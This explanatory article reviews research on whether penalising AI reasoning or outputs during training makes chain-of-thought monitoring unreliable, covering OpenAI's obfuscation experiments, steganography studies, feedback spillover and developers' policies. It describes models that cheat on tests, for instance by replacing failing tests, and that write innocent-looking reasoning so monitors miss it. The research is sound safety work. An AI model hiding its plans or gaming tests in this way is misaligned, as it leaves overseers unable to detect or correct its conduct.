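OpenAI concluded that the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that reasoning can help with a bad plan without revealing it. Someone plotting a revolution can write train times in a notebook that the secret police read, as long as he doesn't write down what the trains are for. This is a good objection, and the math test doesn't answer it, because the monitor in that test was looking for calculations with no innocent purpose.

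The essay also treats Astra's shortened reasoning as evidence of mens rea, in the sense of consciousness of guilt. Courts draw this inference from defendants who hide evidence. Astra's behavior suggests that it could tell what a monitor would object to, but because OpenAI had ordered the attack, the behavior is much weaker evidence of what Astra would do on its own.

People also disagree about the cause of the decline. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or any direct pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the decline was too steep for greater capability alone to explain. It adds that reinforcement learning made reasoning less controllable in OpenAI's March study, whereas Astra's reasoning became more controllable during training.

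OpenAI's November study of the model lifecycle gives some support to each side. It found that models do more without written reasoning when the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, is better at predicting text, which fits Korbak's explanation. But some architecture changes have the same effect, and both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. If all of these contribute, a developer can't protect monitorability just by avoiding one technique. Better prediction is also a basic goal of training, so that part of the problem will be hard to avoid.

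In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in UK AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. However, reasoning can be informative about what a model will do and still be wrong about why. Mythos 5 openly described much of what it was about to do, so its reasoning might well have scored highly on such a measure. But its claim that the internet was simulated was unreliable, and a penalty graded by intent would have relied on that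 claim.

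## Does penalizing reasoning teach an AI to hide it?

In research announced in March 2025, OpenAI tried to train a model not to cheat by penalizing it when a monitor spotted planned cheating in its reasoning. The model kept cheating without writing about it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes two experiments, and only the second used a penalty.

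### OpenAI's two experiments

The first experiment was the coding run described earlier, in which GPT-4o monitored what was then OpenAI's most capable model. Of the two cheats that worked almost everywhere, one ended the program before all the tests had run and the other made the testing tool skip tests. A simple text search could find both cheats afterwards, so the researchers could work out how many each monitor had caught:

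| What the monitor could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Reading the reasoning hardly affected precision. About 77% of flags from the monitor that read the reasoning matched one of the two cheats, compared with 81% for the monitor that saw only actions. Both figures probably understate precision, because the monitors were also looking for other kinds of cheating.

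For the second experiment, the researchers trained a less capable, "non-frontier" reasoning model on similar tasks. The model could edit the test files, but they told it in the prompt not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if all the tests passed but at least one failed once the researchers undid the model's changes to them. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it saw only the reasoning.

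In one training run, the model earned its reward by passing the tests. It cheated openly, and more often as training went on. By halfway through, the monitor was catching almost all of the cheating. In the other run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged no cheating. This model solved more tasks honestly than the first one throughout training, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

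In OpenAI's published example, the penalized model's reasoning reads like ordinary debugging. It discusses which function might be at fault, and then the model replaces the failing test with one that can't fail. The concealment is incomplete, because the last line of the reasoning mentions adapting the test instead of fixing the code. A monitor with access to the edit could easily have caught it, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cheats this simple escaped detection only because their monitor was shown only the reasoning.

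The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, letting each model attempt a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized model and no more cheats. From about a quarter of the way through, the filter began accepting many more of the penalized model's cheats, while the rate for the unpenalized model stayed low. The drawback of filtering was that, midway through training, the unpenalized model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

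To stop training just before the concealment begins, a developer would need an independent measure of cheating. The researchers had one, but developers usually don't. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of leading models, and advised extreme caution even with light pressure. If a company wants to show users polite reasoning, a second model can summarize the original. Baker and colleagues add that developers may have to accept a somewhat weaker or more expensive model in return for reasoning they can read, a tradeoff the paper calls a "monitorability tax."

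### Why hiding can pay

A simple calculation shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose that

reward = task reward − penalty for flagged reasoning

where passing the tests earns 1 and a flag costs 1. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time and cheats pass 90% of the time. The monitor flags 95% of cheats that the model plans openly, 20% of cheats whose plan it hides, and no honest attempts. The second row of the table gives the average rewards, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

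| Policy | Honest attempt | Open cheat | Hidden cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reasoning penalty | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning penalty, but honest attempts pass 80% of the time | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Action-only penalty that catches 60% of cheats | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The same check, but the penalty is halved if the reasoning shows no plan to cheat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

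With a reasoning penalty, honest work gets more reward than open cheating, so training at first makes the model more honest. This fits the early part of OpenAI's run. But hidden cheating gets more reward than either. Once the model happens to cheat in a few attempts without saying so in its reasoning, training makes such attempts more common, even if the model doesn't know about the monitor or want to deceive it.

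Honest work earns the most in the third row because the tasks are easier. In the fourth row, hiding gains the model nothing, since the check catches the same share of cheats whatever the reasoning contains. But cheating still earns slightly more than honest work, so the model would probably keep cheating and its reasoning would show it to the developer. The check would have to catch more than 70% of cheats for honest work to earn more.

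The last row is an intent-graded penalty, which makes hiding profitable again.

Raising the reasoning penalty may not make honesty the better strategy, because real monitors sometimes flag honest work. With a penalty of 4 per flag, a hidden cheat earns an average reward of 0.10, while an honest attempt still earns 0.20 if the monitor never flags honest work. If it flags just 5% of honest attempts, their average reward falls to zero and the hidden cheat is ahead again. The model can also get better at hiding. Once the monitor flags hidden cheats no more often than honest attempts, a penalty of any size reduces the reward for honesty at least as much as the reward for cheating, so it can't make honesty the better strategy. By the end of OpenAI's run, the monitor was missing nearly all of the penalized model's cheats, so a bigger penalty would have applied to few of them.

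### Later experiments with penalties

In OpenAI's experiment, the model could leave its plan out of its reasoning because editing a test takes little thought. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model needs the words it is penalized for using. The experiments used models that are small by current standards, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The monitor was a program that searched the reasoning for forbidden words. None of the tasks involved cheating.

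In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without naming the sides. In the run that succeeded, it replaced the names with arbitrary stand-ins and answered correctly 98% of the time. The researchers tested whether the stand-ins mattered by starting the model's reasoning with the same one every time, regardless of which side was up. Accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. A similar insertion without a stand-in made no difference. In another task, a model penalized for using story characters' names also disguised names that had never appeared in its training.

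Models don't learn this kind of concealment easily. The model learned it within the six-hour limit in only one of the three final coin runs. The researchers also introduced the penalties in stages and penalized very short reasoning so that the model couldn't simply stop writing. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) likewise found that models have much more trouble hiding useful reasoning inside innocent-looking text than passing a hidden message or reasoning in openly garbled text. For now, the greater risk of penalizing reasoning is that models will leave things out of it, rather than hide them in code.

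*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like OpenAI's on an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each coding problem came with two visible tests, and the researchers kept back a third to catch code written only to pass the first two. They had already trained the model on some examples of this cheat, so the experiment can't show how readily cheating starts. With a reasoning penalty, cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, and the penalty would have looked successful at that point. The model then went back to cheating, and its reasoning no longer revealed it.

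A low monitor score can be misleading in another way. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalized a model with 8 billion parameters for settling on its answer too early in its reasoning, because the easiest way to cheat on their coding task required no working out. They ran two versions of the penalty three times each, and all six runs ended with a median suspicion score of zero. Yet the model cheated on 9% to 16% of attempts in three of the runs and on 88% to 94% in the other three. Runs of the same version differed only in their random starting conditions.

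The models that cheated most had filled the start of their reasoning with generic planning, which postponed the decision until after the part the monitor checked. The researchers could tell the good runs from the bad ones only by running extra tests on the code. Even the good runs may not have been stable, because training stopped after 120 steps and some of the bad runs had turned bad only late in training.

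### Misleading reasoning without a penalty

Models can learn to write misleading reasoning even when their reasoning isn't penalized. Anwar and colleagues also trained models, without a reasoning penalty, on two tasks with badly designed graders. One grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a math problem. The other accepted any translation of a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that compiled, even if its meaning was wrong. In both tasks, models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding a reasoning penalty slowed the growth of cheating but made the reasoning even more misleading.

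*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) found the same problem in three larger open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. Yan and Hewitt rewarded the models for doing the opposite of what the prompt requested, such as exceeding a stated word limit. They didn't penalize reasoning, yet a monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating on average. In the word-limit task, the models' reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but their answers exceeded it.

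This is probably because a model can learn to write long answers without ever reasoning about their length. Graders that reward the opposite of what the developer asked for must be rare, so 18% may be unusually low, but the explanation doesn't require such an extreme mismatch. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted the prompt, the reasoning was still mostly uninformative.

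To fix this, the researchers had another model work out from the first training run what the grader was really rewarding. They then trained again with this description in half of the prompts. The models began to mention the real goal in their reasoning, and the monitor caught 85% of the cheating. It also flagged more of the models trained with a correct reward, particularly when the task was to judge other models' answers.

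These results make it harder to say how much of the concealment in an experiment came from the penalty. OpenAI's experiment is convincing on this point because the model cheated openly in a run without the penalty. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* argues that penalties on outputs can also affect the reasoning.

### When concealment appears and when it doesn't

The calculation above suggests that concealment should be less of a problem when honest work earns a high reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* supports this with its finding that adding easier problems to a model's training can reduce cheating. But the model has to find honest solutions often enough, and their existence alone doesn't prevent concealment. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced concealment on open models in two settings,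 one with an honest solution and one in which only cheating earned a reward. OpenAI's tasks had honest solutions too.

Concealment also depends on how much the model has to write to cheat. Replacing a test with an empty one takes almost no planning. Baker and colleagues think the more elaborate cheats they saw in their most capable model would be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. Penalizing the reasoning behind those cheats might therefore do more to prevent them, because a model that stopped writing the plan might be unable to carry it out. None of the experiments above tested this with a cheat that needed long planning.

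The monitor's design also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* studies AI judges and probes (simple classifiers that read a network's activations). Models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting consistent flaws in them. Monitors that revealed more information through the reward suppressed cheating better, but models evaded them more often. Improved monitors based on these lessons cut cheating from between 70% and 100% to zero in two other tasks, medical chat and biography writing. This is the best evidence that penalizing what a monitor flags doesn't always teach evasion. It is weaker evidence about penalizing reasoning, because a monitor can also look at a model's answers or activations.

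Anwar and colleagues largely prevented concealment by adding a second reward, for reasoning that is informative about the output. For each attempt, the training software calculates

bonus = log(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output after each attempt's reasoning)

The average covers 16 attempts at the same problem. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the bonus is about 1.39 before scaling. If the model writes honest-looking reasoning and then cheats, the bonus is close to zero, because the same cheat would be about as likely after any other attempt's honest-looking reasoning.

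With this bonus, the model stopped cheating on the coding task even though the reasoning penalty was still in place. Cheating never became common on the math task, and on the Lean task it fell but didn't disappear. The bonus doesn't require labels showing which attempts cheated, so a developer could use it against cheats nobody has thought of.

Models might learn to exploit the bonus. When the researchers told a larger model that its grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, it wrote its answer into its reasoning at least twice in 55% of attempts, up from about 4%. The researchers judged that this hardly affected the average bonus. Repeating an answer doesn't tell an overseer why the model chose it, though it isn't concealment.

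### Larger models and lighter penalties

The follow-up experiments on reasoning penalties used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI used a model well below its best at the time. The exact cheating rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often the largest systems would cheat. But the incentive to hide reasoning doesn't depend on model size, and some conditions become more favorable to concealment as models improve.

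More capable models can do more work without writing it down, so more of their cheats will be easy to leave out of the reasoning. They may also have more control over what they write, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's test. Such a model should produce innocent-looking versions of a cheat by chance more often, which gives training more of these versions to reinforce.

A better model also solves a given task honestly more often, which should help. But developers have reason to keep moving to harder tasks, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. Leading models will therefore continue to train on many problems where honest work often fails and cheating would be rewarded.

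Some evidence suggests that light pressure is safe. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalty brought a clear improvement early in training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after it accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, though OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would cause one.

A smaller penalty for each flag does not necessarily mean light pressure, though. Suppose a flag in the earlier example reduces the reward by 0.5 instead of 1. A hidden cheat then earns 0.80, an open cheat about 0.43 and an honest attempt 0.20. With any penalty below about 0.74, open cheating earns more reward than honesty and hidden cheating earns the most, so the penalty encourages the model to hide its cheating but not to stop.

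A strong penalty may even be safer if something else limits how far the model can change. Many developers do this with a second penalty, for drifting too far from the model's starting point during training. Zhou and Tao cite earlier work on monitors that read activations, in which models became honest when both penalties were strong enough. Their own runs used a weak drift penalty, under which cheating and evasion are common.

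DeepSeek's formula can cancel out a reduction in the penalty as well as an increase. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group pass the tests by cheating and the monitor flags half of them. The flagged attempts have an advantage of −1 and the others +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 0.01. A developer who wants to penalize reasoning only lightly would have to stop dividing by the standard deviation, or apply the penalty in only a small part of training.

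## Does penalizing only actions keep the reasoning readable?

In an OpenAI experiment, penalizing a model's reasoning taught it to hide its cheating. The usual advice afterward was to grade only a model's actions, on the assumption that this wouldn't affect its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that training can put some pressure on the reasoning even when the reward isn't computed from it.

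In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues tested the advice to penalize only actions. They found that penalizing a model's outputs also changed its reasoning, even though no one graded the reasoning, and they called this effect feedback spillover.

### Penalties on what the model admits

In the main experiment, an open model with 8 billion parameters received a puzzle and had to submit its answer by running a small program called the verifier. The researchers had replaced the correct answer with a random one, so the only reliable way to succeed was to open the verifier and read the answer stored inside.

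They then penalized the model for admitting this in its output. One penalty applied whenever the output contained the word "verifier". The other used an AI judge, which looked for any mention of reading the verifier's code and never saw the reasoning. The model's reasoning mentioned reading the code about 6% of the time with the judge's penalty, compared with 17% without it.

Early in an earlier training run with a smaller model, for example, the model's reasoning included a remark that the verifier contained the answer. Later in training, the model worked through the puzzle as if it had not seen the answer, but still submitted the stored one.

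Penalties on single words are less worrying than they seem. A model penalized for writing "ground truth" in its outputs also stopped using the phrase in its reasoning, but it often wrote "answer" instead. One passage still noted that the verifier was expecting the answer 22, which a human reader would understand but a search for "ground truth" would miss.

Drori and colleagues also tried two other tasks. In one, a model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and lost reward if its output contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded derivative then also disappeared from its reasoning. The researchers accept that the model had changed how it reasoned, not concealed its reasoning. In the other task, a hint in the prompt revealed the randomly chosen correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A model penalized for mentioning the hint in its output mentioned it much less in its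 reasoning but still relied on it.

### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

The formula for the training update shows how this happens. In its simplest form,

update = reward × (*g*<sub>reasoning</sub> + *g*<sub>output</sub>)

where each *g* is the change to the network that would make that part of the attempt more likely. Yan and Hewitt used the same kind of update in their experiments, with each reward measured against the average of its group. A single number multiplies every token. If the reward consists of a task reward minus an output penalty, the update becomes

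update = (task reward − output penalty) × (*g*<sub>reasoning</sub> + *g*<sub>output</sub>)

The output penalty therefore also multiplies *g*<sub>reasoning</sub>. This matters because a model whose reasoning has just mentioned reading the verifier is more likely to mention it again in its output, since later text depends on earlier text.

Suppose every attempt succeeds and gets a reward of 1, with a penalty of 1 if the output admits what the model did. Suppose also that the model admits it in 60% of outputs after reasoning that openly discusses the verifier, but in only 10% after reasoning that doesn't mention the verifier. The average reward is then 0.4 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so training makes reasoning that doesn't mention the verifier more common. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

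They also describe parametric spillover, which would occur even without that extra term. The same network writes both the reasoning and the output, so training that makes its outputs look safe may make its reasoning look safe too.

Each route has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the output penalty from the part of the update that concerns the reasoning:

update = task reward × *g*<sub>reasoning</sub> + (task reward − output penalty) × *g*<sub>output</sub>

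In the example, open and silent reasoning would then both earn 1. The remedy for parametric spillover is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the output. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo first proposed this, and Drori and colleagues call it "mind and face". Using two models doesn't prevent conditional spillover by itself, because the reasoning model would still earn more for reasoning that leads to a clean output.

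The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. "Detected" is how often the penalized feature still appeared in the reasoning, so a higher figure means less spillover.

| Task and penalized feature | Output penalty alone | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, the word "verifier" | Reward 1.0, detected 0% | Reward 1.0, detected 85% |
| Verifier, admitting to reading the code | Reward 0.45, detected 6% | Reward 0.53, detected 21% |
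| Factoring, the expanded derivative | High reward, detected almost never | Reward 1.0, detected 26% |
| Hints, mentioning the hint | High reward, detected much less than without a penalty | Reward near 0, detected about as often as without a penalty |

The remedies did not reduce reward on the first three tasks but eliminated nearly all of it on the last. Either remedy alone preserved mentions of the hint with a smaller loss of reward. A developer using mind and face would also have to train and run two models.

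Reward targeting has another possible drawback, which these experiments couldn't show because their penalties were only for admitting something. If the penalty were instead for altering tests, reward targeting would keep it from affecting the reasoning, so a plan to cheat that led to passing tests would earn as much reward as an honest plan. The model might learn to keep planning cheats but not carry them out, and that kind of honesty seems unstable.

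Penalizing the act instead of the admission would be simpler. If a grader lowers the reward when an agent's final report mentions altered tests, the agent loses reward for reporting candidly, and conditional spillover then discourages candid reasoning too. A grader that compares the test file with the original lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the report mentions the change. The model then has one less reason to hide what it did, though this check doesn't reward candor.

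The experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, in tasks that the model could only succeed at by doing something it lost reward for mentioning. Commercial training probably contains few tasks this extreme. But the researchers found spillover with the first word-based penalties they tried. When they trained the smaller model for four times as long with the judge's penalty, spillover kept growing and the model also got better at the task.

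### When the reward is wrong

Drori and colleagues added a penalty to a task reward. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, a wrong task reward was enough to make the reasoning uninformative. Two of their three models came from OpenAI and one from the chip company NVIDIA, and on each task they compared a correct reward with a wrong one:

| Task | Correct reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding it |
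| Judge two answers, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model, that people liked equally | Scoring them equally | Giving about 90% of the score to Gemini |
| Write code that passes ten tests | Passing all ten | Passing at least one and failing at least one |

Models trained with the correct reward cheated in 5% of attempts on average. All of these cases came from the coding task, where honest code that failed a test also counted as cheating. Models trained with the wrong reward cheated in 87% of attempts, and the monitor flagged only 18% of this cheating.

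Using a better monitor helped only a little. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average scores on two versions of g-mean² by 0.09 and 0.12. Luna caught no more cheating on the judging task, because the models rarely mentioned preferring Gemini.

"Hiding" may be the wrong word for this, because the monitorability scores were low throughout training. For the most part, the models learned to cheat without ever learning to write about it, rather than writing about it at first and later stopping. Coding was a partial exception, since in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code" while in others it contained a draft that the monitor could check.

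The reasoning could still contribute to the cheating. Yan and Hewitt took reasoning from the models that had learned to exceed the word limit and gave it to the original, untrained models, which then exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of their answers. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which led to a long answer without any statement that the answer should be too long.

### Teaching the model to describe its reward

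Yan and Hewitt call their remedy reward description training. It has four steps:

1. During the first run, save the model's answers to 50 separate questions every ten training steps, along with their rewards.
2. Show another model answers to the five questions where the rewards varied most, and ask it for eight descriptions of what the grader seems to favor.
3. Put each description in an untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
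4. Start training again with the chosen description in half of the prompts. When updating the network, remove the description, so that the model learns to write about the real goal without being told it.

Using the description in only half of the prompts matters because training can favor mentioning the goal only if some attempts mention it and others don't. If every attempt mentioned it, those with high rewards would mention it no more often than those with low rewards.

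Yan and Hewitt measured the improvement with two scores. The first measures whether the reasoning reveals that a particular answer cheats, and its average rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The second measures whether the reasoning reveals that the model had trained on the wrong reward, and its average rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The gap between them comes partly from the coding task, where a model might plan to fail one test but then fail all ten. When the monitor flagged such a plan, it was right about the plan, but the flag counted as a false alarm in the first score.

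The method made cheating easier to see but did little to stop it. The average rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and much of the drop came from one model on the word-limit task.

The descriptions may be more useful than the retrained models. According to one description, exceeding the 1,351-word limit predicted a high reward. A developer who read that could fix the grader without needing a model that openly explains how it exploits the flaw. But the descriptions can be wrong. In a case where the coding reward was correct, according to one description, it favored code that resembled a reference solution over code that was merely right. A person would have to check each description against the grader.

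### A badly drawn rule

Strict liability has a similar weakness if lawmakers describe the harm badly. Suppose a law makes a factory owner pay for any pollution that inspectors measure at one particular pipe. He can satisfy the rule and keep polluting by building a second pipe. His intentions don't affect his liability, and a memo explaining the second pipe could only help the government close the gap, so he learns to write nothing down.

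The rules on reporting cash show how this can happen. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer can avoid a report by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. Congress made it a crime to do this in order to evade a report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew the splitting was illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, Congress removed that requirement in response, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

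The legal scholar Buell (2011) defends this kind of solution in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*. He points out that a law can undermine its own purpose when people learn from it how to change their conduct to avoid its penalties. In his view, repeatedly rewriting narrow rules takes a lot of work and may still lag behind new forms of evasion, while broad standards penalize people who don't deserve it. He thinks the best way to identify evaders is to consider their state of mind.

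A developer should hesitate to copy this solution in training, because penalizing intent rewards a model for hiding it. But a developer can rewrite its rule more easily than a legislature can, since it can change the grader between training runs, and reasoning it has never penalized may show what needs changing. Korbak and colleagues worry that if developers keep fixing the flaws that models write about, the process may favor models that don't write about their flaws, even though no single run penalized the reasoning.

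### How the effects compare in size

The best direct comparison comes from Anwar and colleagues, who trained the same models with and without a reasoning penalty on tasks with flawed graders. The monitor's accuracy needs careful reading because it depends on how often the models cheat. A monitor that flags nothing is nearly always wrong when the models cheat on nearly every attempt, so the last column gives that monitor's accuracy for comparison.

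| Task | Training | Attempts that cheated | Monitor was right | A monitor that never flags would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Results only | 96% | 92% | 4% |
| Coding | With reasoning penalty | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Math | Results only | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Math | With reasoning penalty | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Lean translation | Results only | 85% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean translation | With reasoning penalty | 98% | 1% | 2% |

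On the coding task, the advice not to penalize reasoning was clearly right. The model trained only on results cheated more, but the monitor caught nearly all of its cheating. For the model trained with the reasoning penalty, the monitor did no better than one that never flagged anything. On the math task, training on results alone left enough evidence in the reasoning to catch about a third of the cheating, and the penalty removed most of that evidence. On the Lean task, the monitor was almost useless even without the penalty, so the penalty could make it only slightly worse.

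These cheating rates are artificially high because the researchers encouraged the models to find the flaws in the coding and math tasks. When they trained models with correct graders, cheating fell to between 3% and 7% on all three tasks. Repairing the grader therefore reduced cheating far more than the choice of penalty did.

Anwar and colleagues also found that readable reasoning isn't necessarily informative. They scored reasoning from 0 to 4 on two measures from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. On the coding task, legibility was 4 with or without the reasoning penalty. Coverage was higher with the penalty (1.7, compared with 0.8 without it), even though the penalized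 reasoning was much less useful for catching the model.

Penalties on outputs are harder to compare with penalties on reasoning, because no study here tested both on the same model and task. In Drori and colleagues' experiment with the AI judge, mentions of the verifier's code fell by about two-thirds under a penalty on outputs. In OpenAI's experiment, a direct penalty on reasoning reduced the share of cheating the monitor caught from almost all to almost none. These results fit the idea that direct pressure has a stronger effect, but the models, tasks and monitors all differed.

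Existing models offer some evidence that spillover is usually incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open models with misleading hints. In 55% of the cases where a model acknowledged a hint's influence in its reasoning, it left this out of its answer. Models almost never acknowledged the influence only in the answer. So training did not make these models as guarded in their reasoning as in their answers, though it may still have made their reasoning less candid.

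Training on results can make reasoning more informative for a while. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on several kinds of tasks, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Average g-mean² rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. Training on varied tasks, including ones that required following detailed instructions, helped most.

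Xiong and colleagues tested something different from Yan and Hewitt, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Xiong and colleagues mostly put hints in the prompt and checked whether the reasoning revealed the hints' influence. They attribute the improvement partly to models paying more attention to the prompt. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the reasoning needed to reveal the grader's real preference, which the prompt didn't mention. Paying closer attention to the prompt may therefore make a model more open about a hint without making it more open about a faulty reward.

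The case for action-only penalties is therefore strongest when the grader checks the act itself and the prompt describes what the grader rewards. Developers can't assume either condition holds for every task in a large training run, so they also need to measure monitorability during training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considers it very plausible that spillover from outputs has affected OpenAI's models more than the company's accidental grading of a small amount of reasoning.

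## What do AI developers do, and what followed when they graded reasoning by mistake?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they avoid training against their models' reasoning, but both have done it by accident in models that people later used. These accidents are useful evidence because they happened in commercial training runs, which are far larger than the experiments on reasoning penalties.

### The norm and its exceptions

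The norm began as a mild request in July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues recommended that leading developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability," where CoT stands for chain of thought. The paper had more than 40 authors, including researchers at Meta, according to Quartz's *Scientists from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, and Meta warn*.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went further in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal," not to train reasoning to "look nice," and where appropriate to train it only to improve outputs and actions. The Forum also decided not to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because public attention would give them a motive to tidy it up. It accepts that other considerations may override its advice on training. For example, it thinks future research might favor process supervision,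 which grades the steps of a model's reasoning as well as the result, even if this makes models harder to monitor.

OpenAI stated its policy in a May 2026 post on X: "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL" (reinforcement learning). Brockman (2026), one of the company's founders, shared the post. Read literally, the policy covers only penalties for misaligned reasoning during RL. It would still allow a grader that rewards clear or brief reasoning, for example.

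In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not train against any monitoring of its models' reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. One was an accident, and the other was its use of filters that had access to the reasoning when it filtered some of the older models' transcripts that new models learn to imitate. Such filtering can teach a model what its reasoning should look like, even without lowering any reward. Anthropic also pointed out that each model had learned partly from its predecessors' transcripts, and that the earliest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. That incentive may therefore still influence the reasoning of later models that were not directly trained under it.

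Google DeepMind's safety team describes a more flexible approach. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) see "a tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is important. Their team has also developed a framework for working out when a developer can optimize the reasoning without making it much less legible. The framework implies that some kinds of pressure are acceptable, but it is a research tool and doesn't commit Google to any way of training its models.

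Researchers at Meta signed the position paper, but that doesn't commit the company to it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had graded R1's reasoning, but that describes how it trained one model, and its current policy may differ.

### OpenAI's accident

OpenAI discovered its mistake after building a system that automatically detects when a grader can read a model's reasoning during training. It ran the system on past training runs and found that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

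OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, whose published review describes four kinds of evidence:

- **The grader's scores.** OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read it but had slightly different prompts.
- **Monitorability.** The models' scores on the tests by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.
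- **A second training run.** OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- **Deliberate pressure.** OpenAI also graded reasoning on purpose in several experiments, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more attempts than the accident had in any released model.

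Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the accident probably did little harm. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large, obvious effect very unlikely, but the reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention something alarming, such as a goal of gaining power.

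### How a score can stay flat while something important disappears

In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the scores of only those attempts. That would be 15 attempts per million over the whole training run, though the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The model might learn to omit these remarks without otherwise changing its reasoning.

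The comparison of graders would probably miss this. Two graders that can't read the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would hide a difference of 0.1%.

The monitorability score would not show this either, because it mostly measures other things. A remark about gaining power makes no difference in a test of whether the reasoning reveals a hint's influence. Even if some test cases did include such remarks, losing them might barely change the average. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of 10,000 test cases, including ten that contain a remark about power. If those remarks disappear and the monitor misses those ten cases, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.4 points.

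Counting the remarks directly would work much better. If a model normally makes about ten in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000. But the developer has to know what to look for and have kept a version of the model from before the accident.

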